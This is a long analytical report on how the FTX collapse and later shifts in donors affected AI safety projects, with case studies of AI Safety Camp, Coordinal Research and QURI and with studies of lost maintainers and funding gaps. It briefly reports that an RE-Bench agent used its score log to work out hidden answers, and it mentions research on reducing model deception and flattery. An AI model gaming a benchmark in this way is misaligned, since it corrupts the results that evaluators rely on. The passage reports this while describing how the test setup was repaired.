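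By the summer of 2023, uncertainty about the fund's income was already delaying grants. Open Philanthropy offered to give it $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million, and EA Funds reported on 21 December that donors had given enough to claim the full amount. The match and the donors' $1.75 million came to $5.25 million, enough for a little over nine months of grants.

The FTX collapse was only part of the reason for the shortage. EA Funds was also separating its staff from Open Philanthropy's that year, and the Long-Term Future Fund's chair, who worked for both, was preparing to step down. The fund therefore had to find new donors and new leadership while more people than usual needed its money.

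### AI Safety Camp after the collapse

AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams of newcomers spend about three months on a research project, had already received its FTX money. After the collapse, its organisers froze $255,000 in case the estate demanded it back. In early 2023 they asked Open Philanthropy to replace it, without success. That June they froze a year's salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator had to leave. The two remaining organisers ran the ninth edition as volunteers in early 2024.

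That edition had about 130 participants on 26 projects, while the first eight had averaged 31 participants. The cuts affected the quality of the support more than the number of places. The organisers had less time to assess proposals and help the teams. They later estimated that a bare-bones edition would cost $58,000 and a properly staffed one with stipends $313,000. The frozen money would have paid for four bare-bones editions or most of a properly staffed one.

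They also commissioned Arb Research to estimate the camp's impact. AI Safety Camp quoted a preliminary result of one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. At that rate, $255,000 would have produced between 8 and 21 researchers. This is a very rough guide to how many researchers were lost to the freeze, because the camp kept running anyway. A critic also objected that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, so a headcount is a poor measure of a training programme's value.

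The FTX collapse explains why the camp suddenly lost money, but not why other donors didn't make up the loss. Oliver Habryka had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against a grant. He felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps, but thought the newer research leads were markedly weaker and was excited about only a small fraction of the teams. The organisers said Open Philanthropy didn't support them because their programme didn't fit its grant categories and because one of the organisers had publicly criticised it for supporting AI companies.

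Former participants judged the camp very differently from Habryka. Six of them worked at Apollo Research, including both of its founders, and one gave €5,000 because he thought the lack of funding was insane. Both assessments could be right, since Habryka was judging plans for a new edition and the alumni were mostly remembering older ones.

The camp survived on smaller donations. Its tenth edition drew 405 applications for 32 projects. The organisers told donors that the camp could not continue without private support. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $200,000, including $110,000 in matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*. The eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026, as planned, and the organisers were raising money for a twelfth that spring. More than three years after the collapse, they still had to raise money for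 each edition separately.

### Two projects that came through

The Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's non-profit, had received $1.25 million from FTX. Its staff wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. They set it aside and by 2024 had returned it to the estate, less legal and administrative costs. They called this a particularly straightforward decision because they had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. METR, which began as the center's evaluation team, still tests AI models.

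The center gave up nearly five times as much money as AI Safety Camp froze, but it had much less disruption. It had unspent cash and a well-known founder, and its other donors stepped in quickly. The quality of its research may have helped it attract those donors, but a strong team without such contacts could easily have fared worse.

The Inverse Scaling Prize survived partly through good timing. The Future Fund had supplied the prize money for this contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Such tasks could reveal cases where training encourages unwanted behaviour. Entries closed on 27 October 2022, two weeks before the collapse, so participants had already done their work. The organisers had over 80 submissions and still awarded seven prizes in the second round, after four in the first.

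Open Philanthropy gave $49,500 to FAR AI, the non-profit behind the contest. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Inverse Scaling Prize* dates the grant to December 2022, so it very likely replaced some of the lost FTX money, though Open Philanthropy's description doesn't mention FTX. The same site lists five more grants to FAR AI, the latest for $919,000 in 2025.

Open Philanthropy also ran a successor to the Future Fund's essay competition on AI. The new contest accepted essays published since 23 September 2022, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, so people who had started writing before the collapse could still enter. It awarded $225,000 to six entries.

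### Why so few losses are on record

It is hard to find a technical alignment project that demonstrably ended because of FTX's collapse. The fund's website and grant database went offline, and the archived copies list fewer grants than the fund's totals suggest. Nobody appears to have published a systematic follow-up of the 76 AI grants.

Grantees also had good reason to keep quiet. Even the notice that the clawback deadline had passed included a warning to assume that FTX's lawyers would see readers' comments. A researcher who had spent a $40,000 grant and moved to another job would have gained nothing by writing about it in 2023.

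The silence could therefore mean that most projects found other money or had already finished, or that many stopped without anyone noticing. The career-change grants show that some individuals had to change their plans, but not how many of them worked on alignment. A follow-up is still possible, because the archived pages list many of the grantees and the legal risk has mostly passed.

### How concentrated the donors are in 2026

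The field has far more money than it had in 2022, but most of it comes from one place. Coefficient Giving accounted for over 70% of the AI safety grants counted for 2025. One way to measure concentration is the effective number of donors,

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is each donor's share of the total. Ten equal donors give N = 10. If one donor has 70%, the sum is at least 0.7² = 0.49, so N is at most about 2, however many others there are.

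Small teams have somewhat more choice of funders than this suggests, because they need only small grants. In 2025 Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving, with less than 2% of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, according to its announcement as reposted by Granted AI. But even a well-established organisation can depend on one large grant. Redwood Research, for example, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

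The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled money from many donors, closed in 2026, and Longview Philanthropy closed its similar Emerging Challenges Fund the same year. Giving What We Can explained in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it couldn't apply its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to the successor, which has a new team and a different scope. Ordinary donors therefore have fewer independently assessed funds to choose from, at least for now.

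The successor rarely gives more than $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. EA Funds gave it a full-time team, which should make decisions faster than a part-time one. The managers' main worry is the reverse of the one in 2023. They expect a lot of new money soon and think the field has too few organisations to use it.

Donors can also now share the cost of a grant more easily. On Habryka's new platform, described in Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, they use the same evaluators and split the cost of projects that several of them like. The first round has already been decided. A project with four donors giving equal amounts would lose only a quarter of its income if one of them failed. But donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, so the platform doesn't guarantee a second year of funding.

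Some organisations also became more careful about their own reserves. Effective Ventures, a charity group that had relied on FTX money, listed runway requirements and "guardrails to prevent projects from running out of funding in a disorderly way" among its lessons. A reader quoted these in *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”* and pointed out that FTX would have been a risky donor even if it had been honest. The cryptocurrency Ethereum lost about three-fifths of its value in the year to November 2022, so the fund might have had to cut its grants sharply even without the fraud.

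The equivalent risk in 2026 is a fall in the value of AI companies. One commenter on Chen's questions thought an 80% drop within two years was not that unlikely, and reported a 10% estimate from Claude. Another suggested that the loss of funding might matter less in that case, because AI would probably be advancing more slowly and safety research would be less urgent. The FTX collapse did not slow AI progress. Even if a fall in AI companies' value did, researchers would still need income, and small teams could break up years before anyone needed their work again.

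## Two founders' accounts of stopping: Coordinal and QURI

Most of the researchers who lost FTX money kept quiet about it. In 2026, two founders publicly explained why they were stopping. Ronak Mehta wound down Coordinal Research, which had tried to build a platform for automated safety research and never found a large funder. Ozzie Gooen stopped new work at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which makes software for estimating uncertain quantities, but arranged for its main tools to keep running. Founders have an interest in how their decisions to stop are seen, so Mehta's explanations in particular need checking against other evidence.

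### From an incubator to a declined budget

A researcher using Coordinal's platform would type a request, such as repeating a paper's experiment with one change. The system would set up an isolated computer in the cloud, gather background material, write the code, run the experiment and return a report with a record of each step. Mehta expected AI companies to automate research no matter what anyone else did, and he wanted safety research to benefit early.

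He left a machine learning job in autumn 2024 and joined Catalyze Impact, an incubator that helps founders find each other. His first partnership there ended in January 2025. He then teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, an independent alignment researcher, and they spent much of the next six months applying to large funders but didn't win a grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund rejected Coordinal because it had applied as a for-profit company, which the fund couldn't support. Thibodeau reported that the founders had told the fund about their switch to a non-profit only two weeks before the decision, too late for that round. In *What makes an AI startup net positive for safety*, from April 2025, Thibodeau wrote that they had been moving towards a non-profit for two months but still wondered whether a startup could bring more money into the field.

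The money they did raise came through Manifund. Mehta's account there shows six donations, from $12 to $85,000, totaling $125,062. By the time they withdrew the money, they had become a for-profit company after all, so the donations became an investment under a contract called a SAFE, which gives the investor a right to shares later. If somebody buys the company, Manifund will return any proceeds to the donors' balances on the site.

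Mehta and Thibodeau split in October 2025. Mehta found another cofounder in November, and that partnership ended in late January 2026. He thinks both splits were right and that he should have made them sooner.

Alone again, Mehta made a final push to finish a web application that anybody could use and to set a record score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The application failed in mid-February, when a friend tried it and couldn't work out the interface. Mehta was burned out and decided to do no more unless somebody paid for it. Coefficient Giving had been talking to him since December and was interested in an organisation that would automate replicating research. He sent a budget of $1 million for one year. In April the foundation said no, citing too little research experience.

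### What the RE-Bench score measured

METR's RE-Bench consists of seven machine learning research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. In one, the AI agent has to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the program initially takes 300 seconds, a human expert's solution takes 94, and Google's model got it down to 47.

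The tasks have different units, so METR converts each result to a common scale:

score = (a − s) / (r − s),

where a is the agent's result, s is the result of the code it starts with, and r is the result of a human-written reference solution. An agent that improves nothing gets 0, and one that equals the reference gets 1. If the starting code earns 20 points, the reference 60 and the agent 85, the score is 65/40, or about 1.6.

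Mehta's average over the seven tasks rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month. At first his agent made just over half of the reference solution's improvement, and by the end it comfortably beat the reference. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so he attributed the gain to his scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, recover from errors and keep track of a long task. He ran the full set about 17 times and single tasks about 77 times, for a total of 196 task runs. They cost about $30,000, or roughly $150 each.

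This is a good result for one person, but it probably overstates how much better the agent became. Mehta removed outliers before averaging and tuned the scaffold on the same seven tasks he used to measure it. Some of his changes also repaired the test. For example, he fixed faults in the scoring scripts, which could raise the average, and stopped the agent from using its score log to work out hidden answers, which should lower it. The starting and final figures therefore don't measure quite the same thing. Scores also varied widely between tasks, and by the end only three tasks were well above the reference. If the other four had all scored exactly 1, those three would have had to average about 2.5 to produce the final average.

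Mehta wrote that he saw little point in taking the result further because newer models already matched or beat it. Google's figures don't support this. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in February 2026, both well below his result. The comparison is loose, though. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) leaves out two tasks that need internet access. It also generally counts the best of 16 attempts at each remaining task, which would tend to raise the model's score.

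Results from Anthropic's newer models support his claim better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives the share of successful attempts in METR's published runs, not the average score. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 11% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 4 19%. Its successor Opus 4.6, out by February 2026, succeeded 97% of the time. Anyone with access to Opus 4.6 could probably get much of what Mehta's month of work had added to Sonnet 4.

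He was therefore right that the score would not have stayed impressive for long. But testing whether his scaffold also improved a stronger model would still have been worthwhile. One pass through the seven tasks would have cost about $1,000 at his average price, or perhaps several times that with a more expensive model. If the scaffold still helped, he would have had a result that outlasted Sonnet 4. He sent his results to METR, got no clear follow-up and didn't press.

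### How far $125,000 goes

More than half of the $125,000 went on computing and contractors. That left less than $62,500 to pay two people for six months, or at most about $5,200 each a month before tax, which is very little in the San Francisco Bay Area. When the founders were experimenting most heavily, AI tools alone cost nearly $2,000 a month for each of them. Six months at that rate would cost about $24,000 for the two of them.

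The budget that Coefficient Giving declined shows what Mehta thought the work really needed. It included $250,000 for computing and $750,000 for about five and a half full-time-equivalent staff, at roughly $136,000 a year each. Per month, that is more than twice the pay in the first calculation.

The timing of the funding made things harder. The first donations on Manifund came to $40,062. The final $85,000 came about three months later, and the pair then withdrew everything at once. Mehta had meanwhile been using his savings, by his estimate $5,000 a month. At that rate, waiting through one six-month grant cycle would cost him $30,000, as much as all his RE-Bench computing. The company lasted longer than six months largely because he worked without pay.

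### Can a small grant do harm?

Mehta suggests that a grant too small for the work may be worse than no grant, because it keeps people trying without giving them enough to succeed. The funder loses the money, and the field loses the work those people would otherwise have done.

Suppose a grant of size g leads to a finished project with probability p, the finished project is worth V, and the people involved give up other work worth c. If they would have stopped without the grant, it does net harm when

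pV < g + c.

If the grant is $125,000, the two founders could have done $200,000 worth of useful work elsewhere (c), and the finished platform would be worth $5 million, then p has to be above 6.5%. With a grant that covers only an eighth of what the project needs, p could easily be lower than that. But if the founders would have carried on without the grant, c shouldn't be counted against it, and the expected benefit only has to exceed the $125,000. Mehta was already paying for the project himself when the money arrived, so the second case may describe him at least as well.

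People who give small grants reply that they are cheap trials, most of which should end, and that the few successes will justify the cost of the rest. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* cites Manifund's own record. Timaeus began with $143,000 from its regrantors in 2023 and later joined Resolution. The consciousness researcher Rob Long received $7,200, used it for five weeks of research instead of applying for jobs, and went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Joseph Bloom released SAELens during six months of work on a $25,000 grant. Speed can also matter. The founder of Timaeus, quoted in *When you donate can matter more than where*, said the early money let the group start months sooner.

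Manifund picked these impressive examples because they succeeded. Its list of successes includes about six of the 54 grants it made in 2023, and those six received roughly a quarter of that year's $2.012 million. The list doesn't show whether the other recipients stopped early or carried on for about a year and a half, as Mehta did. Manifund also valued its Timaeus grant as if it were shares in a startup, calculating that $143,000 had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million based on how much Resolution later raised. That figure measures another funder's confidence in Resolution, which has barely begun its research.

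The two views conflict less than they seem to, because "small" means something different in each. Long's $7,200 was tiny but paid for an entire five-week project. Coordinal's $125,000 was more than three times the average Manifund grant in 2023 but paid for only part of a platform.

However, the money would have covered a proper test of the idea. Mehta's best result took one month and $30,000, so he could have afforded four such months. He now wishes he had started the experiments six to ten months earlier. He and Thibodeau had also collected over 400 open questions in AI safety for their system to work on. Coordinal Research put the cost of a typical project at about $100 without graphics processors in its funding request, so trying all 400 would have cost around $40,000.

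A trial also needs an end date. In the same spring 2025 request, the founders were confident they could persuade larger funders within three months. By autumn that prediction had clearly failed, but nobody had agreed to end the project if it did, and Mehta kept going until February. On this evidence, the grant did harm mainly because it had no stopping rule. A funder could have fixed that at no cost by asking for one result by a set date and promising a quick decision on it.

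A single case can't show how often small grants do this. The best test would be to give small grants to a random half of the applicants a funder found equally promising, then compare both groups two years later. If Mehta is right, the funded group should have produced less useful work than the refused group, many of whom would have taken jobs at existing organisations. The damage should also be greatest among people whose grant was a small fraction of their budget. If small grants are good trials, recipients should do at least as well as the refused group, and unsuccessful recipients should stop soon after the money runs out.

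Manifund could run a rougher comparison now, since projects on the site set both a minimum and a larger funding target. Projects that barely reached the minimum might have struggled for longer than those that reached the target or got nothing. Stronger projects tend to raise more money, though, so the comparison would need an independent rating of quality.

### Mehta's other explanations

Mehta also thinks that outsiders can rarely build safety tools before the large AI companies do, and two of his own tools are good examples. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, replaced an early version of his scaffold. His tool for managing several agents at once became more or less a standard feature of Claude Code.

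The companies have since taken on automated safety research as well. In a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods worked (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones.

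This explains why the scaffold lost its value better than it explains why Coordinal failed to get funding. Mehta and Thibodeau described being refused for other reasons. One funder objected to the legal form and another to their research experience. Mehta later wrote that a third declined because he hadn't estimated how much the project would reduce the risk from AI. He had thought such estimates meaningless and still doubts their precision, but believes he should have compromised and supplied one.

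The companies hadn't met every need, either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, published in 2026, argues that researchers need tools to inspect what automated researchers do and judge whether the output is useful. Coordinal had built a similar system, which recorded each command, error and handover between agents, and saved a snapshot of the work at each decision. If Mehta had developed only that part, he might have had a smaller product that became more useful as the companies progressed. Even this isn't certain, because he says the companies have since added similar oversight features to their products.

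The evidence that he tried to do too much is very strong. He described himself as working as head of an organisation, research engineer and cloud engineer, and he ended up with about 350,000 lines of code. He also ran workshops, joined a startup accelerator and worked on a separate line of oversight products. In the original funding request, he and Thibodeau had named four ways the project could fail: AI models might be too weak, computing might cost too much, researchers might not adopt the tools, or the work might speed up AI in general. They didn't mention disagreements between founders or the burden of building everything at once.

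He showed a demonstration early in 2025, so his regret about showing the work too late is only half right. A funder advised him to improve the interface, and he spent a year on a web app that a friend still couldn't use. He took much longer to produce a research result that other people could judge. A score of 1.6 in summer 2025 would have been far above what Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro that November, and he could have included it in every application he submitted afterwards.

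The project's broad scope is the most convincing explanation, because it accounts for the late results and much of the exhaustion. Competition from the companies would probably have made the general platform obsolete anyway, but a narrower project could have produced something useful before then.

### QURI and maintenance mode

Gooen started QURI in 2019 to make software for reasoning about uncertain questions. Its best-known tools are Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges instead of single numbers, and Squiggle, a small programming language for the same purpose.

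A team could use Squiggle to estimate its runway. Suppose it is 90% sure that it will have between $80,000 and $125,000, and 90% sure that it will spend between $8,000 and $14,000 a month. Dividing the lowest funding by the highest spending, and the highest funding by the lowest spending, gives 5.7 to 15.6 months. That range is too wide, because funding and spending are unlikely to both be that good or that bad at once. Squiggle treats each estimate as a probability distribution and can draw thousands of random pairs from the two distributions. If the two amounts are independent, the 90% range for the runway is about 6.6 to 13.5 months.

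QURI was funded by money it raised year by year, mostly asking for much less than $1 million. It had full-time help from a researcher and then a software engineer, but in its last year it was mainly Gooen. QURI's seven years are evidence against a strong version of Mehta's claim, since modest funding can evidently sustain tools that are cheap to run. That funding was less adequate for what Gooen wanted to do next. Because of language models, he had become convinced that QURI should work on AI systems that forecast and build estimates on demand, and he felt particularly constrained by his computing budget.

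When Google DeepMind offered him a job in AI safety, he decided after much deliberation that taking it was worth more than continuing with QURI. He was also increasingly worried that very advanced AI might arrive soon. He gave these clear reasons at the time, so QURI's new research and development counts as retired.

The software is in maintenance mode, meaning QURI keeps it working but doesn't develop it much further. QURI promised to keep hosting Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub (a site for Squiggle models) and RoastMyPost, a newer project. It will also apply security updates, keep dependencies current and review outside contributions when it can. Gooen remains president of the board and keeps a couple of part-time contractors, and QURI has enough committed funding to continue this for at least four years. TransformerLens, which many more projects depend on, had no such funding reserve.

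Users of the tools should therefore notice little change at first. They can keep working with their models but shouldn't expect major new features or quick answers. The arrangement still depends heavily on Gooen, who has a demanding new job, and he doesn't name the contractors in his announcement or say how quickly they will fix faults. QURI's record is also mixed, since two other projects, Foretold and Metaforecast, had been broken for some time before he announced that QURI would formally end them.

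One reader offered to take over QURI and thought this would need about $1 million over two years. Gooen was encouraging but hesitant. He saw a case for handing over Guesstimate and Squiggle, but thought the organisation itself had little to pass on beyond a simple brand and a small community that knew its history. He warned that money for this kind of work was scarce. The FTX Future Fund had been interested before it collapsed, and Coefficient Giving's later forecasting fund closed fairly quickly. His answer was useful because QURI had no staff, and starting a new organisation might have served the reader just as well as taking it over.

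### What each left for a successor

| | Coordinal | QURI |
|---|---|---|
| Code | About 350,000 lines, which Mehta could return to | Working tools that accept outside contributions |
| Data and results | Average RE-Bench scores and a count of runs | Over 90 forum posts, and the models people have built |
| Documentation | A technical outline of the platform | Drafts and notes going back to 2017 |
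| Contact | Mehta, who invites people to get in touch | Gooen, who invites people to maintain or revive the tools |
| Reasons for stopping | Long and unusually frank | Short and clear |
| Money for upkeep | Some unused cloud credits | At least four years |

Coordinal left a better explanation than QURI did, but QURI left better materials. A founder planning a similar platform would learn more from Mehta about what to avoid, but would probably have to write the software from scratch. Mehta and Thibodeau had planned from the start to keep the core code private, because a system that automates safety research could also help people make AI more capable. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the agent, but it applies much less to Mehta's repairs to the RE-Bench setup or to the list of 400 research questions, both of which could have saved other teams some work.

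After the announcement, Gooen released his old notes, which he had used Claude to organise and summarise. Most founders never publish such notes, and sorting them would once have taken weeks. They could help a successor see which ideas QURI had already tried. A model's summary can misstate an old draft, so the originals matter more to anyone who wants to build on them.

A good closure would combine the strengths of both. The founder would state which parts will keep running, who looks after each one and until when. The code would be public, or the founder would explain why it isn't and how trusted people could request it. Each main result would come with its individual scores and settings so that others could check it. The founder would also explain why the work stopped and which next step looked most promising.

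Someone has to do this work when the project has the least money. QURI still had committed funding, while Mehta was exhausted and unpaid. Two weeks of work at $5,200 a month costs about $2,600, or 2% of what Coordinal raised. A funder could hold back that much from each grant and pay it when the team hands over its files, whether or not the project succeeded.

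## What larger studies show about lost maintainers, lost leaders and funding gaps

Larger studies can show how often projects lose their people and how much harm this does, which the seven cases can't. But they cover other kinds of work: popular open-source software, biomedical laboratories and the citation histories of millions of papers.

### Calculating a truck factor

Researchers who study lost maintainers usually start from the truck factor. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), by Avelino and others, introduced a widely used way to calculate it. A program uses the project's history to work out who knows each file. Developers get credit for creating a file and less credit for each change they make to it, and they lose credit as other people change it. As *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) explains, the program then removes the developer who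 is an expert on the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the files have no expert left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

Suppose a small library has ten files and three developers.

| Files | Experts |
|---|---|
| 4 files that load models | Ana |
| 2 files that run experiments | Ana and Ben |
| 2 files that draw charts | Ben |
| 2 files of tests | Chloe |

Ana is an expert on six files, Ben on four and Chloe on two. If Ana leaves, four of the ten files have no expert, which is less than half. If Ben leaves too, eight have none, so the truck factor is 2. If Ben had never learned the two experiment files, Ana's departure alone would leave six files without an expert and the truck factor would be 1, so teaching him those two files is enough to double it.

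The calculation treats all files as equally important. If nothing in the library works without the four files that load models, Ana's departure could stall the library whatever the number is. The program also assumes that whoever submitted the code understands it, which becomes less safe as developers submit more AI-written code.

### How often projects survive losing their core developers

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, applied this method to 1,932 of the most popular projects on GitHub. The truck factor was 1 in 57% of them and 2 in another 25%. All the core developers had left in 315 projects (16%), most often within the first two years. New core developers revived 128 of those 315 (41%). One new person was usually enough, and in 64% of the revived projects that person took over within a year. In about 12% it took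 more than two years.

Thirty-three of the new core developers answered a survey. About half had stepped in because they used the software themselves. Respondents most often credited friendly and active owners with helping them. The most common obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the main repository.

The 41% is probably too high for small research projects because of how the study defines a departure. It counts developers as gone if their last change came at least a year before the latest change by anybody. If a project's only developer stops and nobody touches the code again, those two changes are the same, so the project doesn't count as abandoned. Many small research repositories probably end this way. The sample also left out projects whose owners had labelled them as unmaintained.

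Other errors go in the opposite direction. Some people counted as gone will come back. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites a study of 18 projects in which 45% of core developers stopped contributing for at least a year, and those who abandoned a project had a 35–55% chance of returning. A successor with a new name also doesn't count as survival, so Safety Gym would be dead on this measure despite the Peking group's rebuild.

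For alignment software, the survey's findings about rescuers are more useful than the survival rate. If users are the most likely rescuers, a library such as TransformerLens has hundreds of candidates, while the code behind a single paper may have none. The projects in the study also had many contributors when they lost their core developers, with a median of 32 for those that survived and 47 for those that didn't. In about half of the rescues, everyone who took over had contributed before. A two-person project has hardly any other contributors, so its best chance may be to find a successor before anyone leaves.

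### Why maintainers say they stopped

For *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, Coelho and Valente (2017) searched the 5,000 most popular projects on GitHub for ones that seemed unmaintained. They emailed 414 developers to ask why maintenance had stopped and got 118 replies. They also collected reasons that developers had published in 36 project descriptions. After excluding projects that were complete or might restart, they had 104 failed projects.

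| Reason | Projects |
|---|---|
| A stronger competitor appeared | 27 |
| Nobody needed the software any more | 20 |
| The main developer had no time | 18 |
| The main developer lost interest | 18 |
| It relied on outdated technology | 14 |
| The code was too hard to maintain | 7 |
| Conflict, legal trouble or a takeover | 6 |

Six projects had more than one reason. The 47 entries in the first two rows are mostly superseded or unnecessary software, whose loss probably did little harm. The 36 entries for lack of time or interest are closer to orphaned work, because the software might still have been useful. In 12 of the 27 cases of competition, the competitor was Google or Apple, which controlled the platform the software ran on. Mehta had a similar experience when Anthropic's Claude Code replaced parts of Coordinal's software.

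Of the 118 developers who replied, 82 had received no funding for their projects. Coelho and Valente didn't ask the developers of successful projects the same question, so this doesn't show that money would have saved the projects. But developers can lack time for a project because it doesn't pay them. One developer started a project during a long vacation, found that it needed five or six hours a day, and stopped after going back to work.

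Rescue attempts often failed because of the owners. In five of the failed projects, volunteers offered to become core developers, and each time the owner didn't answer or didn't accept. Copying the code rarely helped either. The typical failed project had 400 copies, but in three-quarters of projects even the most popular copy had 13 or fewer "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. To look beyond failures, Coelho and Valente also checked 348 projects that had almost stopped a year earlier and found signs of recovery in 35, of which 14 had attracted new core developers.

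The study's main weakness is that it relies on developers' own explanations, from fewer than a third of those asked, and it is more comfortable to cite a competitor than to admit losing interest. It also covers only popular software. An alignment tool with forty users is less likely to attract a competitor from Google, so lack of time or interest probably accounts for a larger share of failures among such tools.

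### How long research code stays active

Estimates of how long research code lasts vary widely. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the median lifespan of a repository was 15 days in computational science and five years in computer science. These figures are hard to interpret partly because the earlier study included one-off scripts published with a paper. Such a script may be finished on the day it appears, so its short lifespan is weak evidence of how long software meant for other people to use will last.

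A newer study, *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), covers only tools, in a field close to alignment. It examined 27 repositories of software for testing how well machine learning models perform on unusual or hostile inputs. On 21 January 2026, only five were active. The other 22 (81%) had gone at least 180 days without a change to the main version of their code.

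But 180 days is a strict limit. When Avelino and colleagues tested different limits, a six-month one would have wrongly counted 41% of core developers as gone at some point, because they later returned. A one-year limit would have done this to 18%. Safety-Gymnasium would have counted as inactive six months after its last recorded update, in early June 2026, although people were still using it.

Tools that go much longer without a change probably don't recover. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) studied software related to AI fairness and found that inactive repositories had often gone two to four years without a change. *SemRepo* (2026), which covers research software much more broadly, found that many repositories get little sustained maintenance after publication, and that popular ones do only slightly better.

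All these studies count changes to code and don't test whether it runs, which can be misleading. Lucid's last recorded change came two months after its notebooks stopped working on Colab, so a 180-day rule would have counted it as active for about eight months after they broke. Some code also works for years without a change, and the same rule would count it as inactive. For alignment, it would be more useful to take a random sample of papers from each year and try to reproduce one main chart from each. This would probably take a few hours per paper.

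### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers may leave a project because it's going badly, so it's hard to tell whether a departure caused the decline that follows. Economists have avoided this problem by studying departures caused by death.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who lived. The bereaved co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. According to MIT News, the fall took several years to appear. It was steeper for those who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's, but no steeper for those whose collaborator had been well connected to funders. This suggests that losing the scientist's ideas hurt the co-authors more than losing favours did.

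A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), seems to contradict this. It followed whole subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, comparing 3,076 of the scientists' narrow subfields with about 31,000 similar ones. Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

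Both results can be true because they describe different people. The collaborators lost somebody they had relied on, while outsiders became more willing to enter a field that no longer had a dominant figure. The outsiders didn't publish more overall, so they were partly shifting effort from other subjects. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the scientist's collaborators controlled much of the funding or formed a close-knit group.

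The effect on a whole subfield depends on what share of its papers the collaborators write. In the study, they wrote about 11%. The table applies the same percentage changes to that case and to a hypothetical alignment agenda in which collaborators write 80%.

| Papers by | Biomedical subfield, no death | Biomedical subfield, after a death | Small agenda, no loss | Small agenda, after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
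| Collaborators | 11 | 8.7 | 80 | 63.4 |
| Everyone else | 89 | 96.7 | 20 | 21.7 |
| Total | 100 | 105.4 | 100 | 85.1 |

The biomedical total is close to the study's overall estimate of a 5.2% rise, which is too uncertain to rule out no change. The small agenda shrinks by about 15%. At these rates, any field shrinks if collaborators write more than about 29% of its papers.

Nobody knows whether the same percentages hold in alignment, and the 2019 study warns against applying its results to fields with a different structure. Biomedical research has many specialists who could move into a neighbouring topic, but an alignment agenda with two full-time people may have nobody working on related topics. After the debate group left OpenAI, for example, no outsiders rushed to work on obfuscated arguments. A departure is also less disruptive than a death, because someone who takes another job can still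 answer questions unless the new employer objects or they no longer have time.

I would therefore expect the loss to collaborators to carry over better than the gain from newcomers.

### Gaps between grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually gives its main research grant, the R01, for four or five years, after which a laboratory can apply to renew it. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) covers only grants that the NIH renewed, so every project in the study had passed review. About a fifth of them still had a funding gap of more than 30 days, and the median length of these gaps was 88 days. One cause, unrelated to the quality of a laboratory's work, was that Congress passed the federal budget late.

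Tham and colleagues linked university payrolls to tax records to see what happened to the staff. Their main sample was about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01. A funding gap left three more people in every 100 with no US earnings, on top of the seven or eight who would have had none anyway, an increase of about 40%. About half of those extra people seem to have left the country, and most published less than before.

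Students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most, with a rise of 6.1 points, while professors' employment didn't change. In laboratories with several R01s, a gap had almost no effect on anyone. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that much of the damage happens early. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had started another job before the money arrived.

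The main weakness is that funding gaps aren't completely random, because laboratories that had to resubmit their application were more likely to have one and may have been weaker. But the results held up when Tham and colleagues adjusted for the number of resubmissions, and laboratories with a second grant showed no effect, which also suggests that money was the cause. The tax records don't show why people left, or what those abroad were doing.

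An alignment researcher living on one grant is in much the same position as a postdoctoral researcher in a single-grant laboratory. Alignment researchers can probably find jobs at AI companies more easily, so a funding gap may push fewer of them out of research altogether. A gap could still end a project with a truck factor of one, since it can't continue without that person. The laboratories in the study had about eight people each and could usually carry on after losing one.

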